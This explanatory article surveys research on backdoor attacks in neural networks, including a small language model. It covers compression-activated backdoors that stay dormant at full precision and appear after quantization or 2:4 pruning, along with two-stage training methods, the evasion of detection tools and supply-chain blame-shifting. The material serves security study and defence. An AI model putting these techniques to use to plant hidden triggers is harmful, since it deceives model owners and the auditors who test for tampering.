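# Model compression and backdoor attacks: when compressed networks lose robustness to poisoned training

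## Backdoors, compression and shared training: the basics

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a visual pattern, a word or some other condition the attacker chooses. Model compression makes a trained network smaller and reduces the computing resources needed to run it. Compression is a routine step before a model is put to use, so the model that somebody tests for backdoors often differs slightly from the one that later runs. Researchers disagree about what compression does to a backdoor. Some have shown that it can activate one, others that it makes one harder to detect, and others that it removes one.

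### A white square in the corner

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack in the form that most later work still uses. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) gives a clear example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. The attacker picks 10% of the training images, paints a white 3 × 3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each, covering 9 of its 1,024 pixels, and changes their labels to class 0, "airplane". A network trained on this mixture learns to tell the ten classes apart, but it also learns to label any image with the square as "airplane".

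Corrupting the training data in this way is called poisoning. In shared training, described below, the term also covers corrupting the updates that participants send. Some attackers leave the labels unchanged and add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, which makes the poisoned images harder to spot by eye.

Two numbers describe the result. In their definitions, f(x) is the model's answer to input x, y is the correct answer, T(x) is x with the trigger added, and t is the attacker's target class.

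Clean accuracy = (number of clean test inputs with f(x) = y) ÷ (number of clean test inputs)

Attack success rate = (number of test inputs outside class t with f(T(x)) = t) ÷ (number of test inputs outside class t)

The restriction to inputs outside the target class follows the definition in *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026). Without it, real airplanes with a square on them would count as successes, and a classifier with no backdoor would score about 10% on ten equally common classes. Not every paper applies the restriction, so small differences between published rates mean little. Pandey and Ye, for example, average over all inputs. Their CIFAR-10 model reached a clean accuracy of 90.8% and an attack success rate of 99.8%.

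An owner who tests a backdoored model on held-back clean images will probably miss the backdoor, because accuracy on those images barely changes. When Gu and colleagues backdoored networks that read handwritten digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points compared with a network trained on clean data, and in some runs it fell. They also backdoored a traffic-sign detector and stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Inside the detector, they found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. A backdoor can thus occupy identifiable parts of a network, which matters for any method that deletes parts.

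### Three ways to make a network smaller

Training normally produces a full-precision model, with each weight stored as a floating-point number of 32 or 16 bits. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, and sometimes also the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for each input. The usual scheme is uniform: it lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of the weights and moves each weight to the nearest grid point. In the signed, symmetric version that Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, set out, a weight w becomes a b-bit integer q, and the network then computes with the value ŵ:

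q = clamp(round(w / s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1)

ŵ = s × q

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring grid points. Clamping replaces any integer outside the two limits with the nearer limit. A common choice of scale is the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(b−1) − 1, so the largest weight just fits. A more general version adds an integer offset, the zero-point, which suits values spread unevenly around zero.

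For the weights 0.70, 0.23 and −0.36, the scale at 4 bits is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, because the integers run from −8 to 7. At 8 bits the integers run from −128 to 127, so the scale is 0.70 / 127, or about 0.0055.

| Weight | w / s at 4 bits | Integer at 4 bits | Value used at 4 bits | Integer at 8 bits | Value used at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 127 | 0.700 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 2 | 0.20 | 42 | 0.231 |
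| −0.36 | −3.6 | −4 | −0.40 | −65 | −0.358 |

Rounding changes a weight by at most half the scale, which is 0.05 at 4 bits and less than 0.003 at 8 bits. A smaller scale would reduce this rounding error but increase clipping error, because large weights would fall outside the range the integers can represent. For example, with a scale of 0.05 at 4 bits, the weight 0.70 would need the integer 14, but the clamp would cut it to 7 and the network would use 0.35 instead.

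At 4 bits, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 in this example rounds to 0.20. This matters for security because two full-precision networks can differ in all their weights and in their behaviour, yet become the same network after rounding.

Pruning removes weights from a network. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning on Compressed Neural Networks*, distinguish unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, from structured pruning, which removes whole groups of weights, such as a neuron or an image filter. A simple structured method sums the absolute values of the weights in each filter and deletes the filters with the smallest sums, along with the parts of the next layer that use their output. The paper's experiments removed 80% this way. Engineers usually then fine-tune the pruned network, training it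 a little further to recover lost accuracy. Quantization keeps every weight at lower precision, whereas pruning removes some weights and leaves the rest at full precision, so there is no reason to expect the two to affect a backdoor in the same way.

Distillation trains a new, smaller network (the student) to imitate the outputs of the large one (the teacher). For a photograph of a cat, the teacher might assign 90% to "cat", 8% to "dog" and the rest to other classes, and the student learns to reproduce those proportions, not just the correct label. The student doesn't need to copy any of the teacher's weights. It inherits behavior, good or bad, through the teacher's outputs on the inputs chosen for distillation.

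### Why models run at 8 and 4 bits

Quantization is the most common of the three for finished models, mainly because it saves a lot of memory and computation for little work. Nagel and colleagues calculate that going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for multiplying matrices by a factor of 16. At 8 bits, it usually needs neither retraining nor labelled data. Small devices may require quantization. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* that a trained model can take a few hundred megabytes, while most such devices have only a few, and that many of their processors cannot do floating-point arithmetic.

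Large language models have the same problem at a different scale. According to calculations in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 take up 140 GB at 16 bits, which requires at least two 80 GB graphics processors, and 35 GB at 4 bits, which fits on one. The loss in quality is generally small. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 family in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*. They found that 8-bit floating point was practically lossless, 8-bit integers lost 1–3%, and 4-bit weights did about as well as 8-bit integers. Developers now publish compressed versions themselves. For example, the 4-bit release of the 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) loses 0.6 points of average accuracy.

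At 4 bits, some models lose much more than the average. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports drops on one medical test of 1.7% for one model and 19.7% for another of similar size, under the same quantization method. Losses grow below 4 bits, and *QUASAR* (2026) notes that 3-bit and 2-bit integer formats still lack dedicated fast software. For those reasons, deployment mostly stops at 4 bits, as does most research on backdoors.

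### One round of federated learning

Federated learning is training in which participants keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them. Google uses it for its phone keyboard, and hospitals and banks are natural users because they often may not pool their records. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round into five steps:

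1. The server selects some of the available participants.
2. They download the current model.
3. Each trains it for a while on local data and works out the change in the weights. That change is the update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, in the basic method by averaging, with more weight for participants who hold more data.
5. The server adds the result to the shared model, and the next round begins.

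When the participants are phones, a round might involve 50 to 5,000 devices out of millions or billions, and training might take 500 to 10,000 rounds. A single hostile phone may take part once or not at all. Organisations such as hospitals typically train in groups of 2 to 100, and most of them take part in every round, so one hostile hospital could attack the model throughout training.

An attacker can enter at step 3 by poisoning the local data, as with the white squares. The server never sees that data. A participant can also skip the prescribed training and write the update directly. Avent and colleagues treat this as the stronger position, because poisoned data affects the server only through an update, and an attacker who writes the update can also enlarge it to outweigh the honest participants' updates in the average. An attacker who controls the server can do all of this and more.

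Backdoors can also enter through downloaded models and compression tools. Many users download finished models from public repositories, and Gu and colleagues warned that an attacker could publish a backdoored model there or substitute it for a good one. Someone could also tamper with a compression tool's code; *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists malicious code alongside poisoned data and altered weights as a standard route for planting backdoors. An attacker can even exploit a tool that nobody has tampered with, because its rounding rule is public and the attacker can prepare a model with that rule in mind.

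Compression can enter federated learning at two points. Participants often compress their updates before sending them, to save bandwidth, and someone may later compress the finished model for deployment.

### What "compression reduces robustness" can mean

In most of the literature on neural networks, robustness means resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes made at the time of use that cause an honestly trained network to give a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues call these "bugs in non-malicious models". The maker of an adversarial example searches for a weakness that training left by accident, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and chooses its trigger in advance. This requires some influence over the model before anyone uses it.

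Research on compression and adversarial examples is separate from research on backdoors, and its results are mixed. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites a finding that 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than their full-precision counterparts. Thorsteinsson and colleagues found that compression sharply reduced resistance and also lowered ordinary accuracy, but that brief fine-tuning on adversarial examples restored much of the resistance. Neither finding establishes how compression affects a trigger that an attacker has deliberately trained into a network.

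In *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?*, a paper on federated learning for medical images, Usynin, Klause and colleagues (2022) write that compression "can significantly reduce robustness" under training-time attacks such as backdoors. They cite the 2021 paper by Ma and colleagues, but their statement can be read in three ways, and that paper directly supports only one of them.

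Compression can activate a backdoor that someone designed to stay dormant until the model is compressed. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with full-precision models that did not respond to the trigger. After conversion to 8 bits with two standard, unmodified tools, the attack success rate came close to 100%. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the same effect for both pruning and quantization. Such backdoors are compression-activated, though papers on rounding often call them quantization-conditioned. An ordinary backdoor, like the white square, is one whose maker did not consider compression.

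A different claim is that compression weakens detection. In this case, an ordinary backdoor works both before and after compression, but detection tools stop finding it once the model is compressed. Pandey and Ye tried five detection methods on two datasets. At full precision, 2 of the 10 tests found the backdoor, and at 8 bits none did, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. Both detections came from the same method, so the fall from 20% to zero is a result about that method.

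Experiments by Usynin and colleagues do not support the broadest claim, that compression makes ordinary poisoning more effective even when the attacker did not plan for compression. With two participants, one of them hostile, 8-bit quantization made no significant difference to the strongest insider's attack. When the attacker had to work from a similar model instead of the target itself, quantization improved robustness by up to 20%. However, the experiments used adversarial examples rather than a fixed trigger, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

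The distinction affects when an owner should test a model for backdoors. Tian and colleagues conclude that owners should run security tests on the compressed model, since the full-precision one may look clean. Pandey and Ye's first recommendation is to run detection tools before quantization, since they may fail afterwards. Each recommendation suits one threat and could miss the other. The following sections examine the three meanings separately, along with the opposite view that compression removes backdoors because it leaves a network less spare capacity to memorise a trigger.

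## How rounding can activate a hidden backdoor

Rounding maps every weight in an interval to the same value, so many full-precision models round to the same quantized model. Most of them behave much like the quantized model, which is why quantization is usually harmless, but a few do not. An attacker who controls training can search for a full-precision model that correctly classifies images containing the trigger but whose quantized version assigns them to the attacker's class.

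### How 125 small errors add up

Suppose a trigger sets 125 inputs of one neuron to 1, and the neuron's output is the score for the attacker's class. The score is then the sum of the 125 weights. Fifty of them are 0.06, the other 75 are −0.04, and the rounding step is 0.1.

| Number of weights | Value before | Sum before | Value after | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
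| 75 | −0.04 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 125 | | 0 | | 5.0 |

Before rounding, the positive and negative weights cancel, so the trigger adds nothing to the score. After rounding, the positive weights are 0.1, the negative ones are zero, and the score is 5.0. Each weight changes by only 0.04, but the changes add up because all 125 weights increase. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so a rise of 5 multiplies the odds of the attacker's class by about 148.

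Random errors would mostly cancel. If each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, its standard deviation is 0.1 / √12, or about 0.029. The sum of 125 independent errors then has a standard deviation of √125 × 0.029, or about 0.32. A shift of 5.0 is more than 15 times that, so chance would practically never produce it. For n weights and a rounding step s:

Largest possible sum of aligned errors = n × s / 2

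Typical sum of random errors = s × √(n / 12)

The gap between aligned and random rounding errors widens as the number of weights, n, grows, because the aligned total grows in proportion to n and the random total only with its square root. With 125 weights, the aligned total is about 19 times the random one. A filter in the last layers of ResNet18, a common 18-layer image classifier, adds up 4,608 products, which raises the ratio to about 118.

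For the same range of weights, the step at 8 bits is about 18 times smaller than at 4, which would cut the shift in the example from 5.0 to less than 0.3. An attacker who expects 8-bit rounding therefore needs many more weights to move in the same direction, in one large layer or across several. Large networks have enough weights for this. With a step of 0.0055, the 4,608 weights of that one filter could still shift a score by as much as 12.7.

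The example also depends on ordinary images leaving the 125 inputs close to zero. Otherwise rounding would raise the attacker's score on clean images too, and the owner would notice the loss of accuracy. This is a reasonable assumption because Gu and colleagues found neurons in their backdoored traffic-sign detector that fired only when the trigger was present.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, proved a limit on what such changes can do. Call the lead of the correct class's score over the next-highest score the margin. Changing the weights can alter the answer to a given input only if

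margin ≤ √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. L is the maximum rate at which the scores can change as the weights change. The factor √2 appears because the margin compares two scores, and it drops out for a single score. In the example, L is √125, or about 11.2, and the change has size 0.04 × √125, or about 0.45. Their product is 5.0, so the aligned errors have exactly the largest effect possible for a change of that size.

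Sufficiently fine rounding therefore cannot activate a given backdoor. However, the limit is conservative. When Evans and Tanner applied it to one image and a ResNet18 compressed by pruning, it guaranteed the same answer with 10% of the weights removed, but the answer did not change until 17% were removed. An owner would also struggle to use the limit as a safety test, because the relevant margin is on images with the trigger, and the owner doesn't have those.

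In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) looked for aligned errors in attacked models, mainly in a small language model. They measured how far the model's output was from what the attacker wanted, before and after quantization. In attacked models, rounding consistently brought the output closer to the attacker's goal across prompts. In clean models, the changes were small and had no consistent direction.

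They then moved the full-precision weights slightly in the direction opposite to the rounding errors before quantizing, which suppressed the backdoor. When they shuffled the same corrections among the weights of each layer, they needed a correction at least twice as large, and it worked much less well. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the corrections but changes which weights receive them, so much of the effect depends on how the errors are arranged across the weights.

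### Training a network for two behaviours

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence from image classifiers. It first tested whether changes not designed to exploit quantization could still make a network misbehave once quantized. After random noise was added to the weights of 40 copies of AlexNet, an older image classifier, their accuracy losses from quantization were no more than 13%. In 40 networks with ordinary backdoors, quantization changed the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points on average.

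Making a network sensitive to weight changes in general did little to make it fail after 8-bit rounding. An AlexNet trained this way still classified 82.4% of images correctly after rounding, while one trained specifically to fail after rounding dropped to 22.3%. An attacker therefore has to target the particular weight changes that rounding causes.

Hong and colleagues built a backdoor that rounding activates by adapting quantization-aware training, a standard method in which engineers simulate rounding while the network is still learning so that it comes to tolerate the errors. The attack uses the same simulation to train for two goals at once. The full-precision model should classify every image correctly, with or without the trigger, and its quantized versions should assign images with the trigger to the attacker's class.

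They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, using a white square in the corner as the trigger. They attacked AlexNet, ResNet18, VGG16 and MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices. Evans and Tanner later repeated the experiment with their own code and averaged five runs. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Network and data | Hong and colleagues, 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Evans and Tanner, 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
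|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 9.6 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 14.8 | 91.8 | 78.2 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 9.2 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 11.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 11.3 | 99.2 | 100 | 24.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 29.3 | 30.8 | 96.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 90.3 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.5 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 0.8 | 96.8 | 93.7 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 0.4 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 0.6 | 97.9 | 99.2 |
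| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 22.1 | 94.2 | 98.8 | 1.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.4 | 99.4 | 100 | 0.8 | 73.4 | 98.7 |

These rates appear to include images that already belong to the target class, so a model without a backdoor would still score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. ResNet18's 11.3% on CIFAR-10 would then be close to the rate for a model with no backdoor. The backdoor was already partly active at full precision in two of Hong and colleagues' models, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 (29.3%) and ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet (22.1%).

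The attack was weakest on VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, where rounding to 8 bits barely changed the model's response to the trigger. Evans and Tanner found the same, but in both studies the backdoor worked at 4 bits. Evans and Tanner suggest that VGG16 learned the trigger better on Tiny ImageNet because that dataset has almost twice as many training images, but they didn't test this explanation.

The smaller step at 8 bits probably also plays a part. When Hong and colleagues gave the attacker's aim less weight in training a ResNet18, the attack's success rate at 8 bits fell from 99.2% to as little as 85.9%, while at 4 bits it stayed at 100%. They attribute this to the smaller changes that 8-bit rounding allows. Lower success at 8 bits does not occur in every network of this type. When Yang and colleagues ran the attack on VGG13, a slightly shallower relative, it succeeded 96.6% of the time at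 8 bits on CIFAR-10. On their ResNet18, it succeeded 98.2% of the time at 8 bits and 97.5% at 4 bits.

Checking accuracy on clean images would not have exposed the attack. Hong and colleagues' compromised ResNet18 scored 93.3% on CIFAR-10 at full precision, 91.4% at 8 bits and 88.6% at 4 bits. An honestly trained ResNet18 scored 84.7% at 4 bits, so the compromised model lost less accuracy from rounding to 4 bits than the honest one. The other three networks showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, probably because the attacker had accounted for rounding during training and the honest developer had not.

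### When the owner rounds differently

An attacker prepares a model for a particular grid, but the owner chooses the grid. In the example with 125 weights, any step between 0.08 and 0.12 still rounds the weights of 0.06 up to one step and the weights of −0.04 to zero, so the score is between 4 and 6. With a step of 0.13, all the weights round to zero and the trigger has no effect. With a step of 0.07, the negative weights round to −0.07 instead of zero, and the score becomes −1.75, which counts against the attacker's class. A compression-activated backdoor should therefore survive small differences between grids but may fail when they are large.

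Hong and colleagues tested one common difference between quantization schemes. Layer-wise quantization uses a single scale for all the weights in a layer, whereas channel-wise quantization gives each filter its own scale. Their test used a cruder attack that destroys the model's accuracy after rounding and involves no trigger, so the results apply to backdoors only by analogy.

A ResNet18 prepared for layer-by-layer rounding fell from 93.2% accuracy to 10.0%, the level of random guessing, when its owner rounded it layer by layer at 8 bits. It kept its 93.2% accuracy when the owner rounded it channel by channel. AlexNet and VGG16 also stayed accurate at 8 bits when the rounding method differed from the one they were prepared for, but MobileNetV2's accuracy collapsed under either method.

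The attack worked better when the attacker prepared for channel-wise rounding. At 8 bits, the accuracy of all four networks fell to between 10% and 13.4% under both methods. The effect was less consistent with fewer bits. Under layer-wise rounding, the same ResNet18 recovered to 78.7% accuracy at 7 bits and 51.6% at 4 bits. The major software frameworks support channel-wise rounding as a default, so an attacker who follows the defaults has a good chance of matching the owner's choice. Evans and Tanner used channel-wise rounding throughout, and their backdoors activated in most cases.

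Hong and colleagues also tested their backdoor on three quantization methods designed to limit rounding damage. The first, OCS, deals with unusually large weights, which would otherwise stretch the grid. It did not stop the backdoor in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate stayed above 99% at 8 bits and between about 70% and 78% at 4 bits. This fits their finding that the backdoored ResNet18's weights had the same distribution as those of a clean one, with no suspicious outliers for such a method to remove.

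The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on the other two methods, so those results are unreliable. For ACIQ, which limits extreme activations, the main text gives a success rate of 99.4% at 8 bits, while the appendix gives 12.0%. For OMSE, which picks the scale with the smallest squared error, the main text gives about 25% and the appendix gives 97.7%.

Attackers also depend on the owner not changing the weights before quantizing. In Hong and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning the whole model removed the backdoor. Yang and colleagues study only deterministic rounding, which always maps a given weight to the same grid point.

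### TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile

Researchers often simulate quantization in their own code, which may differ from the tools people use in practice. Ma and colleagues attacked tools built for practical use, TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones and small devices, was on more than 4 billion of them by 2020. Facebook's PyTorch Mobile was still a test release at the time.

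Their first attempt, which resembled Hong and colleagues' method, trained for all the aims at once and was unstable. After about 50 passes through the training data, the 8-bit model's accuracy on clean images began to fall and then fluctuated. The attack success rate rose but also fluctuated, and there was no good point to stop training.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a conflict between the aims. The full-precision and quantized models share the same weights, so an update that makes one ignore the trigger tends to make the other ignore it too. Rounding makes this worse because a small update may leave a rounded weight unchanged or move it a whole step, so progress on the quantized model comes in jumps.

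They therefore pursued the aims in separate stages. They began with a network whose backdoor worked at every precision, then retrained the full-precision version to respond correctly to the trigger while keeping each weight inside the interval that rounds to the same value. Rounding later discards the changes from this retraining, so the quantized model stays nearly the same while the full-precision model loses its backdoor.

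The results were more uniform than those of the one-stage method. Ma and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet18 and the deeper ResNet50 on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Across the nine combinations, the attack success rates were between 0.2% and 1.0% for the full-precision models and between 98.8% and 100% after conversion with TensorFlow Lite. The rates seem to leave out images from the target class, which would explain why those for the full-precision models are lower than Hong and colleagues' 11.3%, even though the backdoor was almost inactive in both cases.

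Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor here either. The backdoored ResNet18 scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10 after conversion, against 93.4% for a clean one. Converting a VGG16 with PyTorch Mobile raised the attack success rate from 0.7% to 99.5% in both the desktop and phone versions of the tool.

The owner's choice of conversion mode and sample images made little difference to the attack. TensorFlow Lite offers several conversion modes, and models that Ma and colleagues had prepared for one of them reached attack success rates of at least 99.4% in two others. Those modes treat activations differently but round the weights the same way, and this attack relies only on the weights. The owner also supplies sample images, which the tool uses to set the range of the activations. Replacing CIFAR-10 samples with traffic signs lowered a ResNet18's clean accuracy from 92.7% to 90.9%, but the attack success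 rate stayed at 100%.

In the 2023 revision of their paper, Ma and colleagues compare the worst result of each attack published by then. The worst result for their own attack is 98.8%, and for Hong and colleagues' attack it is the 30.8% for VGG16. The comparison is rough because the studies used different networks and data. Ma and colleagues also expect Hong and colleagues' results to vary widely between runs, because the results of another one-stage attack, by Tian and colleagues, did.

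Evans and Tanner's repeated runs only partly support this. At 8 bits, the standard deviation was below 2 percentage points in seven of their eight cases. In the eighth, VGG16 on Tiny ImageNet, it was 47.5 points, with an average of 73.4%, which is possible only if some runs succeeded almost completely and others almost completely failed. One-stage training thus seems reliable for most of these networks but unpredictable for a few.

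Ma and colleagues reported the attack to Google. The TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting its software would not solve the problem, because the cause lies in the general design of post-training quantization, which rounds a model after training. This makes sense because any tool that always rounds to the nearest grid point gives an attacker the same freedom.

### Models that arrive already quantized

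In the attacks described so far, the model's owner does the rounding. But quantizing a model well takes expertise, and some repositories offer models that somebody else has already quantized. Pan, Zhang and colleagues studied this supply chain in *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* (2021). Their attack, QUASI, also leaves the full-precision model harmless until an ordinary quantization step completes the backdoor. They report success rates near 100%, but in Ma and colleagues' comparison QUASI's worst result was 82.0%, for a VGG13 that classifies images of skin conditions.

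Pan and colleagues warn that a quantized model from a third party can contain a backdoor and that, in 2021, almost no working method existed for checking such a model. Ma and colleagues note that many detection tools need gradients or internal activations, which a converted TensorFlow Lite file does not readily provide, and that rebuilding a floating-point version from the file takes detailed knowledge of the format. A company that ships one model in several formats would also have to repeat the inspection for each, so they expect most owners to inspect only the full-precision model, where a compression-activated backdoor is designed to escape detection.

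The second warning is that QUASI can shift blame away from the model's provider. If a deployed model misbehaves, people would normally suspect whoever trained it. But the provider can show that the full-precision model handles the trigger correctly, so the fault seems to lie with the person who quantized it. An investigator could rebut this defense by quantizing the provider's model again and showing that the backdoor appears, but they would need to know the trigger.

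## How pruning, distillation and tampered compression tools can do the same

Rounding changes each weight only slightly, so an attacker who relies on it needs many small errors in the same direction. Pruning removes a weight entirely, and one removal can be enough. In distillation, an attacker can influence the student only through the teacher's outputs, and researchers disagree about whether what the student learns this way counts as a backdoor. If the attacker controls the compression step, the original model can be clean.

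### Pruning away the weight that hides the backdoor

Suppose a neuron outputs the score for the attacker's class, and its two inputs have weights of 0.6 and −0.3. A trigger sets those inputs to 5 and 10, while ordinary images leave both near zero.

Score before pruning = 5 × 0.6 + 10 × (−0.3) = 0

Score after pruning = 5 × 0.6 = 3.0

A tool that removes small weights deletes the −0.3 weight, because it compares the weights and ignores the inputs they multiply. The trigger then raises the score by 3, which multiplies the odds of the attacker's class by about 20. The weight that hides the backdoor has to be smaller in magnitude than the one that carries it, or pruning would remove the one that carries it instead. In a real network, many small weights can together cancel a few large ones.

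Tian and colleagues tested the idea in 2021, when other work on compression-activated backdoors covered only quantization. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a model, a repository tests it for backdoors, and an owner downloads and compresses it. The owner checks the compressed model's accuracy but relies on the repository's test for security. The attack exploits the assumption that passing this test means a model will also be safe after compression.

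Tian and colleagues simulated compression during training and trained the full and compressed models' behaviour together, as Hong and colleagues did. They pruned whole image filters, removing the ones with the smallest weights, at an overall rate of 30%. The trigger was a white square. The table gives average attack success rates after compression, in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Network and data | After pruning | After 8-bit quantization |
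|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 89.5 ± 8.3 | 89.7 ± 29.9 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 96.8 ± 1.5 | 88.4 ± 27.8 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 91.0 ± 8.9 | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| VGG16, traffic signs | 92.8 ± 6.9 | 87.3 ± 17.7 |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 99.4 ± 0.3 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| MobileNetV2, traffic signs | 99.2 ± 0.2 | 82.7 ± 26.9 |

Before pruning, the models were at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate on images with the trigger than on clean ones. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points for the VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and by at most 2.3 for the other models. An owner would expect losses of that size from pruning anyway.

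The attack worked more consistently with pruning than with quantization. The median success rate after quantization was above 97% in all six cases, so a few failed runs account for the lower averages. Tian and colleagues suggest that quantization is less consistent because rounding changes a model less than pruning does, which leaves the attacker less room to alter its behavior, and because training through a rounding step requires an approximation that makes the training less precise. Failed runs are a minor obstacle, since an attacker can train several models and publish the best.

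The full models were harder, but not impossible, to identify as backdoored. Tian and colleagues used Meta Neural Trojan Detection, a classifier that learns from thousands of clean and backdoored networks, and set it to flag at most 10% of clean models by mistake. On CIFAR-10, it detected 73% of ordinary backdoors, 66% of those designed for pruning, and 38% when the attacker had also trained the full model to imitate a clean one. They tested only five to ten backdoored models per setting.

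### What the attacker has to guess

A backdoor prepared for one pruning rate may fail at another. In Tian and colleagues' tests, backdoors prepared for a pruning rate of 30% often weakened quickly at other rates. Preparing them for a range of rates largely solved this. At pruning rates between 30% and 50%, the attack's success rate then stayed above 89% in every case except a VGG16 model for traffic signs, where it was 65% at 30% pruning.

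The measure of a filter's size mattered little. Some tools add up the absolute values of a filter's weights and others add up their squares, but both rank filters in much the same order. Most backdoors prepared for the first kind of tool still succeeded more than 90% of the time with the second. A method called FPGM instead removes the filters that the remaining ones could most easily replace. It weakened the attack, but four of the six models prepared for a range of pruning rates still had attack success rates above 70%, and two of them exceeded 95%.

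The attack was less tolerant of changes in quantization settings. PyTorch has one quantization backend for phone processors and another for desktop processors, and backdoors prepared for the phone backend never activated under the desktop one. Although the attack used only the weights, its average success fell to between 57% and 99%, depending on the model, when the owner's sample images for setting the activation range were photographs of house numbers. Ma and colleagues' attack stayed at 100% in a similar test, so not all quantization attacks have this weakness.

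Another assumption favours the attacker. Pruning tools usually fine-tune the network as they prune it, but Tian and colleagues used versions that don't, reasoning that an owner may lack the training data.

### The 2:4 pattern

Later work removed some of this guesswork by targeting a form of pruning with a fixed rule. Graphics processors multiply numbers in regular blocks, so they gain little speed from zeros scattered at random. To create the regular 2:4 pattern, the tool divides each row of a layer's weights into groups of four and sets the two smallest in each group to zero, ignoring their signs. Nvidia's processors have supported the pattern since the A100, and using it can make a network up to twice as fast.

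The rule can discard large weights that are in the same group. Take a row of eight weights, with 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the first group and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the second. Pruning removes 0.7 and 0.6 but keeps 0.4 and 0.3. Some tools therefore reorder the columns before pruning, and the inputs to match, so the reordering itself doesn't change the layer's output. Swapping 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.2 and 0.1 would let this row keep its four largest weights. All the rows of a layer must share one order, so the tool searches for the order that keeps the largest total. Reordering is a problem for an attacker because it changes which weights are removed.

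Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Silent Until Sparse* with a two-stage attack, as Ma and colleagues had done for rounding. The first stage puts the backdoor into the half of the weights that pruning will keep. The second adjusts only the other half, until the full model no longer responds to the trigger. Pruning then deletes those adjusted weights and leaves exactly the backdoored network from the first stage.

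The attack works only if pruning removes the intended half of the weights. One version limits each weight meant for removal to the median of its group of four, which is enough if the weights aren't reordered. A stricter version uses the median of the whole row as the limit. Pruning then keeps the largest half of every row, so no reordering could keep a larger total, and the same weights survive. This proves which weights remain, but experiments are needed to establish how well the backdoor works in them.

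Guo and colleagues tested ten networks, eight of them on CIFAR-10, and adapted Tian and colleagues' attack for comparison. The table shows average attack success rates as percentages.

| Attack | Full model | After 2:4 pruning | After 2:4 pruning with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 1.4 | 99.4 | 67.9 |
| Guo and colleagues, group limit | 3.7 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Guo and colleagues, row limit | 4.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

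The older attack worked well when the tool kept the original order, but its success rate fell as low as 29.9% on one network when the tool changed the order. The new attack has the small disadvantage that its full models respond to the trigger slightly more often, up to 9.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues ran two detection tools on nine of the full models, and neither tool singled out the attacker's class in any of them.

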